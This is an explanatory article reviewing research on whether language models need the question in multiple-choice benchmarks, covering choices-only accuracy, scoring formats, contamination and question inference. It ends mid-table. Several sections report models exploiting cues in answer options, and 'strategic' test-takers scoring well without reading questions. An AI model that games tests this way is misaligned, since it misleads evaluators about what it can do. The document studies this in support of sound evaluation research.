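# Do language models use the question in multiple-choice tests? Choices-only prompts, attribution and ablation

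## Multiple-choice tests and the idea of withholding the question

Researchers often measure what a large language model knows by giving it a multiple-choice test. The model gets a question and a short list of possible answers, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, attribute the popularity of these tests to their simplicity and their similarity to human exams. But a high score is only good evidence of knowledge if the model needs the question to find the answer. Researchers can check this by deleting the question and running the test again with only the answer choices. Language models often still score above chance, and researchers disagree about what this shows.

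Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger open the slides for their paper *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) with a question from abstract algebra. It asks for all the zeros of the polynomial x³ + 2x + 2 in Z₇, the number system in which arithmetic wraps round at 7, and offers four answers: (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 2, 3 and (D) 6. Someone who knows the method substitutes each number and checks whether the result is a multiple of 7. Substituting 2 gives 14 and substituting 3 gives 35, so C is right. Someone who knows no algebra can also pick C, even with the polynomial covered up, because it is the only option with two numbers.

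An item's *question*, or stem, is the part that asks something (here, the request for the zeros), and its *options*, or choices, are the possible answers. The *gold answer* is the option that the benchmark marks as correct, and the other options are *distractors*. A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a model predict the gold answer without using the ability that the test's designers wanted to measure. In a single item, it may be a coincidence that the gold answer is the only option with two numbers, but this kind of difference becomes a shortcut if the option that differs from the rest tends to be the gold answer across a whole benchmark.

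*Contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can also let a model answer correctly without doing any algebra. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) counts reworded copies as well as exact ones. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models and found higher accuracy on contaminated items than on clean ones. Deleting the question may not expose contamination, because the model probably memorized the question along with the answer and may not recall the answer without it.

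### How a model's choice becomes a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a whole option, an evaluator takes the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens, and adds up the logarithms:

log P(option | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

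This sum is the option's log-probability, or log-likelihood. If the two tokens of an option have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the option has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. A value closer to zero means the text is more likely, and the model's "choice" is the option with the highest value.

What the evaluator adds up depends on the format of the prompt. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out three formats:

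| Format | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, without the options | The full text of each option, one at a time |
| Letter (also "symbols") | The question and all the options, with letters | The letters A, B, C and D |
| Hybrid | The question and all the options | The full text of each option |

In the cloze format, the model never sees the list of options for the polynomial item, so it can't tell that "2, 3" is the only option with two numbers. Scoring by raw log-probability also rules out the gold answer, because the text of option B, "2", is the beginning of option C, "2, 3". Each further token can only lower the summed log-probability, so C can never score higher than B, however good the model's algebra, unless the evaluator also scores a marker for the end of the answer. The hybrid format has the same scoring problem. The letter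 format avoids it because each answer is one letter.

Evaluators know about the bias towards short options and usually correct for it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, and Qian and colleagues also try dividing by the number of characters. Correcting for length doesn't solve the whole problem, because some options are more likely than others as pieces of English, whatever the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) criticizes cloze scoring for mixing up this likelihood with how likely an option is as an answer. One remedy that Qian and colleagues test is to subtract the log-probability that the option has without a prompt, which is already a small experiment in withholding the question.

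These choices change results. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that the accuracy of most models fell noticeably when a well-known benchmark was moved from the letter format to the cloze format. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in format and several other settings, and the second ranking was largely the reverse of the first. They found that cloze scoring is more informative for small models, but that the letter format catches up as models grow. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls a benchmark score "generally uninterpretable" without such details.

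Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, so evaluators have these models write an answer and take the choice from the text. *Global PIQA* (2025) recommends this for any model trained to follow instructions, and keeps log-probabilities for base models, which have no such training. The *BenchMarker* experiments also used written choices, on the grounds that first-token probability is a brittle guide to what a model would answer. A written letter carries much less information than probabilities do, because evaluators can see that an answer changed when the question was removed, but not that the model came close to changing it.

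### Benchmarks and baselines

Four benchmarks recur in research on withholding the question. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. ARC, introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey et al., 2018), has 7,787 grade-school science questions. Its harder part, the Challenge Set, contains only questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong. In HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019), the model reads the start of a description and picks the real continuation over three machine-written ones. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions from 285 graduate-level fields, with an average of 9.67 options each.

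A model's score without the question should be compared with a baseline. The random-guess baseline is the accuracy of picking blindly, which is 25% with four options and roughly 10% on SuperGPQA. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common correct answer. If C were the correct letter in 30% of a benchmark's items, a model that always wrote C would score 30% and beat random guessing without reading anything. Balepur and colleagues therefore compare their models with the majority-class baseline, which is the stricter test, particularly when the prompt contains solved examples from which a model could learn the most common correct letter.

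### Hidden states and attention

For every token in its input, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it updates in each layer. Attention is the step in which one token's hidden state takes in information from the hidden states of others. In decoder-only models, which most of this research tests, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one, so anything that affects the answer letter has to reach that last position. The question usually comes before the options in the prompt, so the hidden states of the options can carry information from the question but not the reverse, and the last token can draw on both.

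### Earlier tests with part of the input missing

A score that a model earns with part of its input withheld is a partial-input baseline. The idea is older than today's language models, and researchers first applied it widely to natural language inference. In that task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, withheld the premise in ten datasets and trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them. On SNLI, one of the two largest, it reached 69.0% against a baseline of 34.3%. On another dataset it scored 85.3%, which only matched the majority-class baseline.

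Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran nearly the same experiment in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and looked for the cause. Their classifier, which used only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of a later dataset, MultiNLI. The clues came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. They had to write one sentence of each kind for every premise, and do it quickly. To contradict a premise, they tended to use "nobody" or "no". To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer.

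Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set by whether this classifier had succeeded. The best of three ordinary systems, which had both sentences to work with, scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the items it got wrong. They took the drop as evidence that the systems relied heavily on the clues. The drop supports that, but 72.7% is still far above chance on items where the obvious clues point the wrong way, and it is hard to see how a system could reach that score without using the premise.

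Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested systems on five datasets of questions about passages. They replaced either the passage or the question with random material, for instance by pairing each passage with a question meant for another. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of machine-generated puzzles, a system with no usable question scored above 50%. On two tasks built from children's books, where the system fills in a missing verb or preposition, a system with no usable passage did slightly better than one given both parts. On SQuAD, where the system has to mark the answer in the passage, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct words, fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. So whether a system can do well without part of the input depends on the dataset and how people built it.

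The closest precedent for the choices-only test is an experiment on SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. Both benchmarks ask a model to pick the right ending from four. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT, a language model of the time, on the endings alone, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still reached 60.4%. Much of what BERT had learned was therefore the difference in style between human and machine writing. They built HellaSwag to remove that difference.

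In all these experiments, the researchers trained a system on the reduced input. Training on thousands of examples gives the system ample opportunity to find clues, so the method is good at detecting them in a dataset. It is weaker evidence about a system trained on complete examples, which may have learned to use better information. Balepur and colleagues instead prompted general-purpose language models without training them for the task. Each prompt contained the options without the question, plus 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. Accuracy beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

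### Three claims about a missing question

Suppose a language model picks C for the polynomial item when the prompt contains only the four options. Going from this result to the conclusion that the model does not read questions involves three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

The modest claim is that the item can be answered from its options alone. Strictly, this is a claim about the item and at least one solver. A choices-only prompt tests it directly, but establishing it requires many items, because a random guess among four options is right one time in four.

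A stronger claim is that the model relies on the options, meaning that its answer to the full prompt would stay the same whatever the question said. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, compare the models to a person who picks the right answer without reading the question, and who could hardly claim to have understood it. The comparison fits the choices-only prompt well but an ordinary test less well, because an ordinary test includes the question, and a student who could have spotted the odd option out may still do the substitution. Testing whether a model relies on the options requires keeping them the same and changing the question. If the polynomial were replaced with x + 1, whose only zero in Z₇ is 6, a model that uses the question should change its answer from C to D. A model can also rely on the options when they don't give the answer away. For example,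 a model that always picked the longest option would rely on them completely and get many items wrong.

The strongest claim is that the model's internal computation carries nothing from the question. If that were true everywhere in the model, the answer could depend only on the options. But a model can also rely entirely on the options when its hidden states contain plenty of information about the question, because that information may not affect the answer. Some hidden states can also lack information that others have, as *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) shows with reading tests, where each question comes with a passage. Across 21 decoder-only models, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage after them, about the same as with no passage at all. When the passage comes last, the hidden states of the options contain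 nothing from it, because earlier tokens cannot draw on later ones. The last token of the prompt can still draw on the passage, and the passage's estimated share of the input's contribution to the answer was 0.335, down from 0.797 when it came first.

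## How accurate models are without the question

A model's *choices-only accuracy* is the share of items that it answers correctly when it sees the options but not the question. Some papers call this "option-only" accuracy. In the format that Balepur and colleagues used, the two prompts for the polynomial item look roughly like this:

| Full prompt | Choices-only prompt |
|---|---|
| Question: Find all the zeros of x³ + 2x + 2 in Z₇. | |
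| Choices: (A) 1 (B) 2 (C) 2, 3 (D) 6 | Choices: (A) 1 (B) 2 (C) 2, 3 (D) 6 |
| Answer: | Answer: |

The model writes a letter after "Answer:". In the choices-only version, the solved examples have no questions either. Other researchers give no solved examples, and some tell the model that the question is missing.

### Results for prompted models

Balepur and colleagues tested four models on ARC's Challenge Set, MMLU and HellaSwag. Anyone can download the models: LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. ("70B" means 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) LLaMA-2 70B had the highest choices-only accuracy, 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the majority-class baseline. They also tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, and the larger versions had higher choices-only accuracy.

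All four models are now old, but later experiments have similar results. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, compared 17 downloadable models of 4 to 72 billion parameters on six benchmarks, two of them in Chinese. They gave no solved examples and took each model's choice from its probabilities. Without the question, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% with it, and Qwen2-72B got more than half the items right on four of the six benchmarks. On ARC's Challenge Set, where the options seem to reveal less about the answer, the 17 models averaged 38.4%.

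Accuracy without the question varies widely between subjects. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% in more than half of MMLU's subjects, but every model was close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often just numbers or "true" and "false". The polynomial item, which has one conspicuous option, is probably not typical of its subject. Larger models are also not always more accurate without the question. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, the small model MiniCPM-3-4B did much worse than LLaMA-3-70B with the question, but without it, MiniCPM-3-4B beat models more than ten times its size.

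*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models, most of them commercial, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Cao and colleagues found an average of 38.4%, but the two experiments used different prompts, items and scoring methods, so the difference is a poor measure of how much models have changed. The results don't cover models released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

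On ARC and MMLU, these models did much better with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, the question added little to the accuracy of three of them (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) when they answered without reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger suggest that these models' scores with the question may come from shortcuts in the options. The small gain could also mean that the models read the questions but couldn't solve them, since SuperGPQA is a graduate-level test. The question helped noticeably more when the same models reasoned before answering.

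*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* removed the passage as well as the question from reading-comprehension tests. Commercial models given no solved examples still beat the majority-class baseline across five benchmarks. This is more surprising than success on MMLU, because the answers in a reading test depend on what a particular passage says, so general knowledge should help much less.

### Reasoning before answering

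Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at guessing from the options. To test this, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran each of their 12 models on each of the three benchmarks, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 comparisons. When the models could see the question, it raised accuracy in 25 of 36 (the paper's introduction gives 27).

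For six of the models, they published exact choices-only scores on ARC and MMLU:

| Model | ARC, immediate | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
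| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

With 1,000 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the differences in the table are about that size or smaller, and only GPT-5 Mini's gains of 6 to 7 points are clearly larger.

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer at higher reasoning-effort settings, but their choices-only accuracy improved little or not at all. The same was true when the models could see the question, so the lack of improvement may be due to these benchmarks and settings rather than to the missing question.

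Even the modest benefit of reasoning depends on the wording of the prompt. The scores in the table come from a prompt that tells the model to use "any strategy necessary" to find the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the test with the standard multiple-choice prompt from Inspect, an evaluation library made by the UK AI Security Institute. With their own prompt, reasoning raised the score in 9 of the 12 pairs in the table. With the Inspect prompt, it raised the score in only 3 of 12, and never by more than 1.5 points. They found that the lower scores came mainly from models declining to answer. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from models answering more often rather than guessing more accurately.

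A training experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. The researchers trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give the correct answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first. Without the question, both versions beat chance on all three benchmarks, and the reasoning version was not much better than the direct one. Its advantage was larger when the question was included.

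Reasoning models can still make substantial use of the options in an ordinary test. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, removing the options and keeping the question. Reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options, and some scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. A model that has both the question and the options can work backwards from an option to see whether it fits the question, which it can't do with the options alone.

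### Comparing the scores with and without the question

It is tempting to divide the choices-only score by the full score and treat the result as the part of the full score that the options explain. Cao and colleagues come close to this when they point out that almost all their models keep over half of their MMLU performance without the question. Qwen2-72B, for instance, scored 48.8% on MMLU without the question and about 82.7% with it. (The second figure is a sum: Cao and colleagues give a score of 70.17% on a filtered version of MMLU, and a drop of 12.53 points from the original.)

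48.8 / 82.7 = 0.59

Qwen2-72B therefore kept 59% of its score. But blind guessing on MMLU earns 25%, which is also 59% of the 42.6% that LLaMA-2-7B scored on the full MMLU. So a weak model could keep 59% of its score by guessing, without learning anything from the options.

The usual remedy is to subtract the chance score from both figures:

(48.8 − 25) / (82.7 − 25) = 23.8 / 57.7 = 0.41

This correction assumes that the solver knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the items and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. For Qwen2-72B, *k* is 0.32 without the question and 0.77 with it, and 0.32 is 41% of 0.77. The correction removes the credit for random guesses, but it doesn't account for partial knowledge, as when a solver rules out two options and guesses between the other two.

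So 41% is a better summary than 59%, but neither number is the share of the full score that comes from the options. Two students, Ana and Ben, could both get exactly Qwen2-72B's scores in different ways. Ana works out every answer from the question when she has one, and looks for clues in the options only when the question is missing. Ben looks for clues first, and reads the question only when he finds none. None of Ana's full score comes from clues in the options. Under the guessing model above, Ben answers about 32% of the items from clues, which is 38% of his full score. Both students still have the same ratio, because it depends only on the scores with and without the question.

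Comparing the two runs item by item helps a little. If a model gets 48.8% of the items right without the question and 82.7% with it, it must get at least 31.5% right in both runs, since the two shares add up to 131.5%. The overlap could be as high as 48.8%. But even a complete overlap wouldn't show whether the model uses the question when it has it, because a model that does use it could also guess many of the same items from the choices alone.

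To tell Ana from Ben, we have to keep the options and change the question so that the gold answer changes too, as with the polynomial item. A set of items built this way is called a contrast set. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set of 820 questions from commonsense benchmarks on which choices-only accuracy is high. They found no sign that their 12 models relied on choices-only shortcuts when they could also see the question. This suggests that the models were more like Ana and that a high ratio would have been misleading.

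### What changes the measurement

Solved examples can affect choices-only accuracy in at least two ways. They show the model that it should guess even though the question is missing, and they may show it what correct options tend to look like. Balepur and colleagues balanced the correct letters in their examples, which should keep a model from learning to favor one letter, but they left testing prompts without examples to future work. The two later studies used no examples, so examples can't be necessary for the high scores. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how many points the examples add.

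The wording of the prompt can affect accuracy more than reasoning does. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger switched to the Inspect prompt, the ARC score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. The switch made less difference to models that answered immediately, and sometimes raised their scores. Command R, for example, rose from 45.3% to 48.6%.

They also tried adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models that were picking a letter only because the format required one might be expected to choose it. Accuracy fell in 17 of 24 comparisons, but never by more than 5 points, and the lowest score was still 37%. So the models usually guessed, and their guesses were much better than chance. The instruction to use any strategy necessary may have encouraged them to guess.

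Refusals are a bigger problem with chat models. Cao and colleagues excluded these models because their extra training may teach them to reject an item with no question. Refusing is sensible, but if the evaluator marks it wrong, a model that could have guessed well gets a low score, and the options seem less informative than they are. Pushing the model to guess avoids this, but the test then measures behavior that ordinary users would seldom see.

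Models sometimes give invalid answers, such as "E" when the options stop at D. Balepur and colleagues scored these 0.25, as if the model had guessed at random, and checked that counting them as wrong didn't change their conclusions. The rule hardly matters for the choices-only prompt, where at least 98.9% of outputs were valid for every model and benchmark. It matters more for Falcon 40B with the full prompt on MMLU. Only 85.2% of its answers there were valid, so the rule added 3.7 points to its full-prompt score but only about 0.3 to its choices-only score. Anyone who compares the two scores should apply the same rule to both and check how often it was used. Evaluators who score the probabilities of the available options don't have this problem, because the model's answer is always one of those options.

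### Classifiers trained on the options alone

Each of these scores depends on the model and the prompt. Balepur and colleagues used the first prompts they tried, and a better prompt or a stronger model might exploit clues that theirs did not. A score obtained by prompting is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the options alone.

The quantity that it bounds has an exact definition. Take a set of options, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that option *i* is the gold answer, among all the items of the same kind that could have those options. A solver without the question can do no better than pick the option with the largest *p*ᵢ, so the best possible choices-only accuracy is the average of that largest probability:

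best accuracy = E[maxᵢ *p*ᵢ]

Nobody can calculate this number directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. But no solver that sees only the options can beat it over many new items. The items must be new because a model that has memorized which option is correct for each list could score higher on a contaminated benchmark. Its score would then overstate how much a solver can infer from options it has never seen.

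One way to get closer to the best accuracy is to train a classifier on the options, as researchers did in the older experiments on inference and story endings. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the gold answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training items where it had some. Otherwise they split the test items at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. The last column below applies the chance correction from the Qwen2-72B example to their results:

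| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (two options) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The raw scores on the two tests are almost the same, but the corrected score on MMLU-Pro is nearly twice as high, because a blind guess among ten options is right much less often. On a separate imitation of MMLU, for which a language model wrote the questions and options, the trained classifier reached 61%.

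Training made a large difference. The same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without training it. GoldenSwag gives an even clearer reason not to trust a low prompted score. Other researchers selected this subset of HellaSwag to reduce the original's problems. Without the question, prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

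Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds on the fraction of items that a solver can answer without the question. This needs a small qualification because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If the classifier had useful clues for 34% of MMLU-Pro and guessed the rest, it would reach 41%. The raw accuracy is a lower bound on the best accuracy possible without the question, and the figure corrected for guessing is a more cautious estimate of how many items can be answered from the choices alone.

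A trained classifier doesn't always beat a prompted model. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and smaller language model, on the answer options of two benchmarks. On HellaSwag it scored 72.1%, compared with 58.5% for the prompted LLaMA-2 70B. On ARC it stayed close to the majority-class baseline, which the prompted models beat. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge that large models acquire in general training. A prompted model also did better on MMLU, where Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% and the trained Qwen3-4B scored 39% in a different study. The higher score gives the tighter lower bound, and which method produces it depends on the benchmark.

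A classifier's failure to pick the right answer from the choices alone is also weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, but on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA it failed to learn even its training items. Qwen3-4B's results had shown that the choices in those two benchmarks contain clues, but DeBERTa couldn't connect ten options to their labels.

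## Where choices-only success comes from

Balepur and colleagues reproduce an ARC item that asks which of four objects will decay fastest. The options are a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core, so the correct answer is D, the apple core. A model that picks D without the question might tend to choose the letter D. It might assign "an apple core" a high probability whatever the other options are, or pick it because the other three are containers. It might infer from the options that the question is about decay, or it might have been trained on the item. These explanations imply different results when the prompt changes, so researchers can partly separate them with experiments.

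### Answer position

Many language models prefer options in certain positions, which raises their scores if the correct answers are often there. To test for this, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options and repeated the choices-only test. Average accuracy on ARC's Challenge Set was 38.37% before shuffling and 38.19% after, and none of the six benchmarks showed a statistically significant change. If the models had depended on a favorite position, their accuracy should have dropped to chance. The result also counts against a simple kind of memorization, in which a model remembers only that the answer to an item was D, because shuffling usually puts a different option at D.

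Position matters more when the prompt contains solved examples. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 items whose questions and options are random words and whose "correct" answers are chosen at random. The items are meaningless, so accuracy should be about 25%. But when the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in every test item and in all five solved examples, some of their 13 models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. A few models, such as GPT-OSS, explicitly mentioned the example answers when they reasoned about a new item. When the researchers replaced the option letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, every model's accuracy fell. Several models came close to chance, but others still scored around 50%.

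A model can get a high score from the pattern of answers in its solved examples alone. This probably doesn't explain the main choices-only results, because those experiments used either no solved examples or examples with balanced answer letters.

### The appeal of single options

Some options look correct or incorrect on their own. A model might have learned that statements containing "always" are usually wrong. To measure this effect, Balepur and colleagues showed their models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. This kept the models from comparing an option with its alternatives. About half of the solved examples in the prompt were gold answers labeled "True", and the rest were distractors labeled "False".

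A true-or-false judgment isn't directly comparable with a choice among four options, so the researchers converted the four judgments on each item into a score:

| Options that the model calls true | Score for the item |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| One or more, but not the gold answer | 0 |
| The gold answer and *m* − 1 distractors | 1/*m* |

The score is the model's chance of picking the gold answer if it guessed at random among the options it called true. If it accepted both the apple core and the glass bottle, it would score 0.5. If it rejected every option, it would score the same as a blind guess.

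Without the question, the models scored lower on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option alone than when they saw all four together. This comparison excludes Falcon 40B, which did very badly at judging single options even with the question. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time. HellaSwag's machine-written distractors may look wrong even without a human-written ending for comparison. Balepur and colleagues also suggest that these models had trouble with the long prompts that four endings produce.

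The scoring rule probably understates what a model can do with single options, because it ignores how confident the model is. Suppose a model gives the apple core a very high probability of being correct and the glass bottle a probability just above one half. It labels both true and scores 0.5, although choosing the option with the higher probability would give the right answer every time. LLaMA-2's scores on single options also rose on all three benchmarks when it always gave its most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one. The higher scores still didn't account for all of its choices-only accuracy, but the gap between the two prompts probably overstates how much seeing the options together helps.

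Cao and colleagues tested the same idea by keeping each gold answer and replacing its three distractors with random distractors from other items in the same subject. If a model picks the gold answer because of features of that answer alone, it should still pick it after the swap. With the question withheld in both conditions, the swap lowered Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU, from 43.9% to 30.7% on CMMLU, and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, another Chinese benchmark. Most models stayed above chance. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's lead over chance shrank from about 24 points to about 10, so features of the gold answer alone may explain part of its success but not all of it.

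An option can be appealing because people write about it a lot. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, Paris is by far the most common topic. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested whether this is enough to find correct answers. For each item, they searched Wikipedia for the passages closest in meaning to the options taken together, matched each passage to the option it most resembled, and picked the option with the most passages. This method doesn't use the question, but it scored up to 9.0% above the random-guess baseline. Correct answers were more prevalent than distractors in all three sources of questions, two of which were private university exams, so memorized test items can't explain the result.

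This shows that prevalence is available as a cue, not that language models use it when they guess. The search used all the options together, so the cue isn't purely a property of single options, and Zotos and colleagues acknowledge that this supplies some context. They tested only factual questions, where they expected differences in prevalence to be largest.

### Relations among the options

Neither experiment on single options fully explains choices-only success. An obvious possible explanation for the rest is that models compare the options with one another. The apple core stands out because of what the other options are. It wouldn't stand out if they were a banana peel, a dead leaf and a piece of bread.

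Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example in which changing one option changed the model's guess. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, and its explanation was that this was the only option not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. Gemini then picked the glass bottle, and its explanation was that the other options all had to do with heating or preserving. This is only one item, but the answer changed when the researchers removed the cue given in the model's first explanation.

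The experiment with replaced distractors can't measure how often this happens, because distractors from unrelated items disrupt several strategies at once. A model can no longer find a meaningful odd one out, eliminate answers to the same question, or infer the question.

*Elimination* doesn't always depend on relations between options, since a model can reject a false statement without looking at the others. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* turned elimination into an explicit procedure for reading tests, in which the model discards distractors one by one. Its accuracy closely tracked ordinary choices-only accuracy, and so did the accuracy of a procedure in which the model invents a passage that would justify an option. The paper takes this as a sign of genuine reasoning. But two methods with similar accuracy can succeed on different items, so the match doesn't show that models eliminate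 options or invent passages without being told to.

### Guessing the missing question

Question inference means guessing the missing question from the options and then answering that question. Balepur and colleagues tested it with two prompts. In the first, they gave the model the options and had it write a matching question. In the second, they gave the model its own question with the same options and asked for the answer.

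The model might not use its own question in the second step, which would make the procedure another choices-only test. To check this, the researchers also paired the options with a random question from elsewhere in the benchmark. Accuracy was lower with the random question in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The models were therefore affected by the question they were given, and their own questions were more useful, or at least less misleading, than random ones.

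On ARC and MMLU, the two-step procedure was about as accurate as the ordinary choices-only prompt, and on HellaSwag it was more accurate for three of the four models. If models silently go through something like these two steps when they see only the options, the two prompts should succeed on mostly the same items. Balepur and colleagues measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of results agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.32, which is well above zero but low enough to suggest that the models also do other things. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the models' answers were partly random.

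The researchers then read 100 of the questions that LLaMA-2 70B had written for ARC, 50 from items where the procedure led to the gold answer and 50 from items where it led to a distractor. In the first group, 43 questions could be answered by one of the options, and 18 of those (42%) had the same meaning as the original question. No question in the second group had the same meaning as the original. For an item about what happens to a log when it burns, LLaMA-2 wrote a question about what happens to the energy stored in a piece of wood, which the researchers counted as a match. None of the matching questions repeated the original word for word, which makes it less likely that the model was reproducing a memorized item.

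Choices-only prompts can fail because the same options can fit more than one question. One item offers aluminum, copper, plastic and water. LLaMA-2 guessed that the question was which conducts electricity best, and picked copper. The real question was which was *least* likely to let electricity flow. LLaMA-2 had found the right topic and correctly answered the question it guessed.

Some successes seem to be luck. For an item about what improves soil texture, Phi-2 inferred a question about the effects of acid rain but still chose the correct answer, the decomposition of plants and animals. To test whether wrongly inferred questions still lead to the correct answer, a human annotator with access to Google answered the questions LLaMA-2 had inferred for another 100 ARC items. On the 57 questions that were answerable but didn't match the original, the annotator scored 0.293 on average. Blind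 guessing would score 0.25, and with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. Inferring the question seems to help mainly when the inferred question is right or nearly right, and fewer than half of LLaMA-2's successes came with a matching question.

### Contamination

Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of choices-only success. Their argument starts from the two experiments already described, in which shuffling the options made little difference but replacing the distractors lowered accuracy a lot. The models therefore seem to need the original set of options. Cao and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized these sets during training, along with the correct answers.

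To test this, they contaminated models deliberately. They selected 30 subjects from MMLU, trained LLaMA-2-7B on the test items from 15 of them, and kept the other 15 as a control group. They did the same with CMMLU and LLaMA-3-8B. Choices-only accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark and model | Subjects | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | Trained | 30.8% | 63.1% | 32.3 |
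| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | Untrained | 27.7% | 36.5% | 8.8 |
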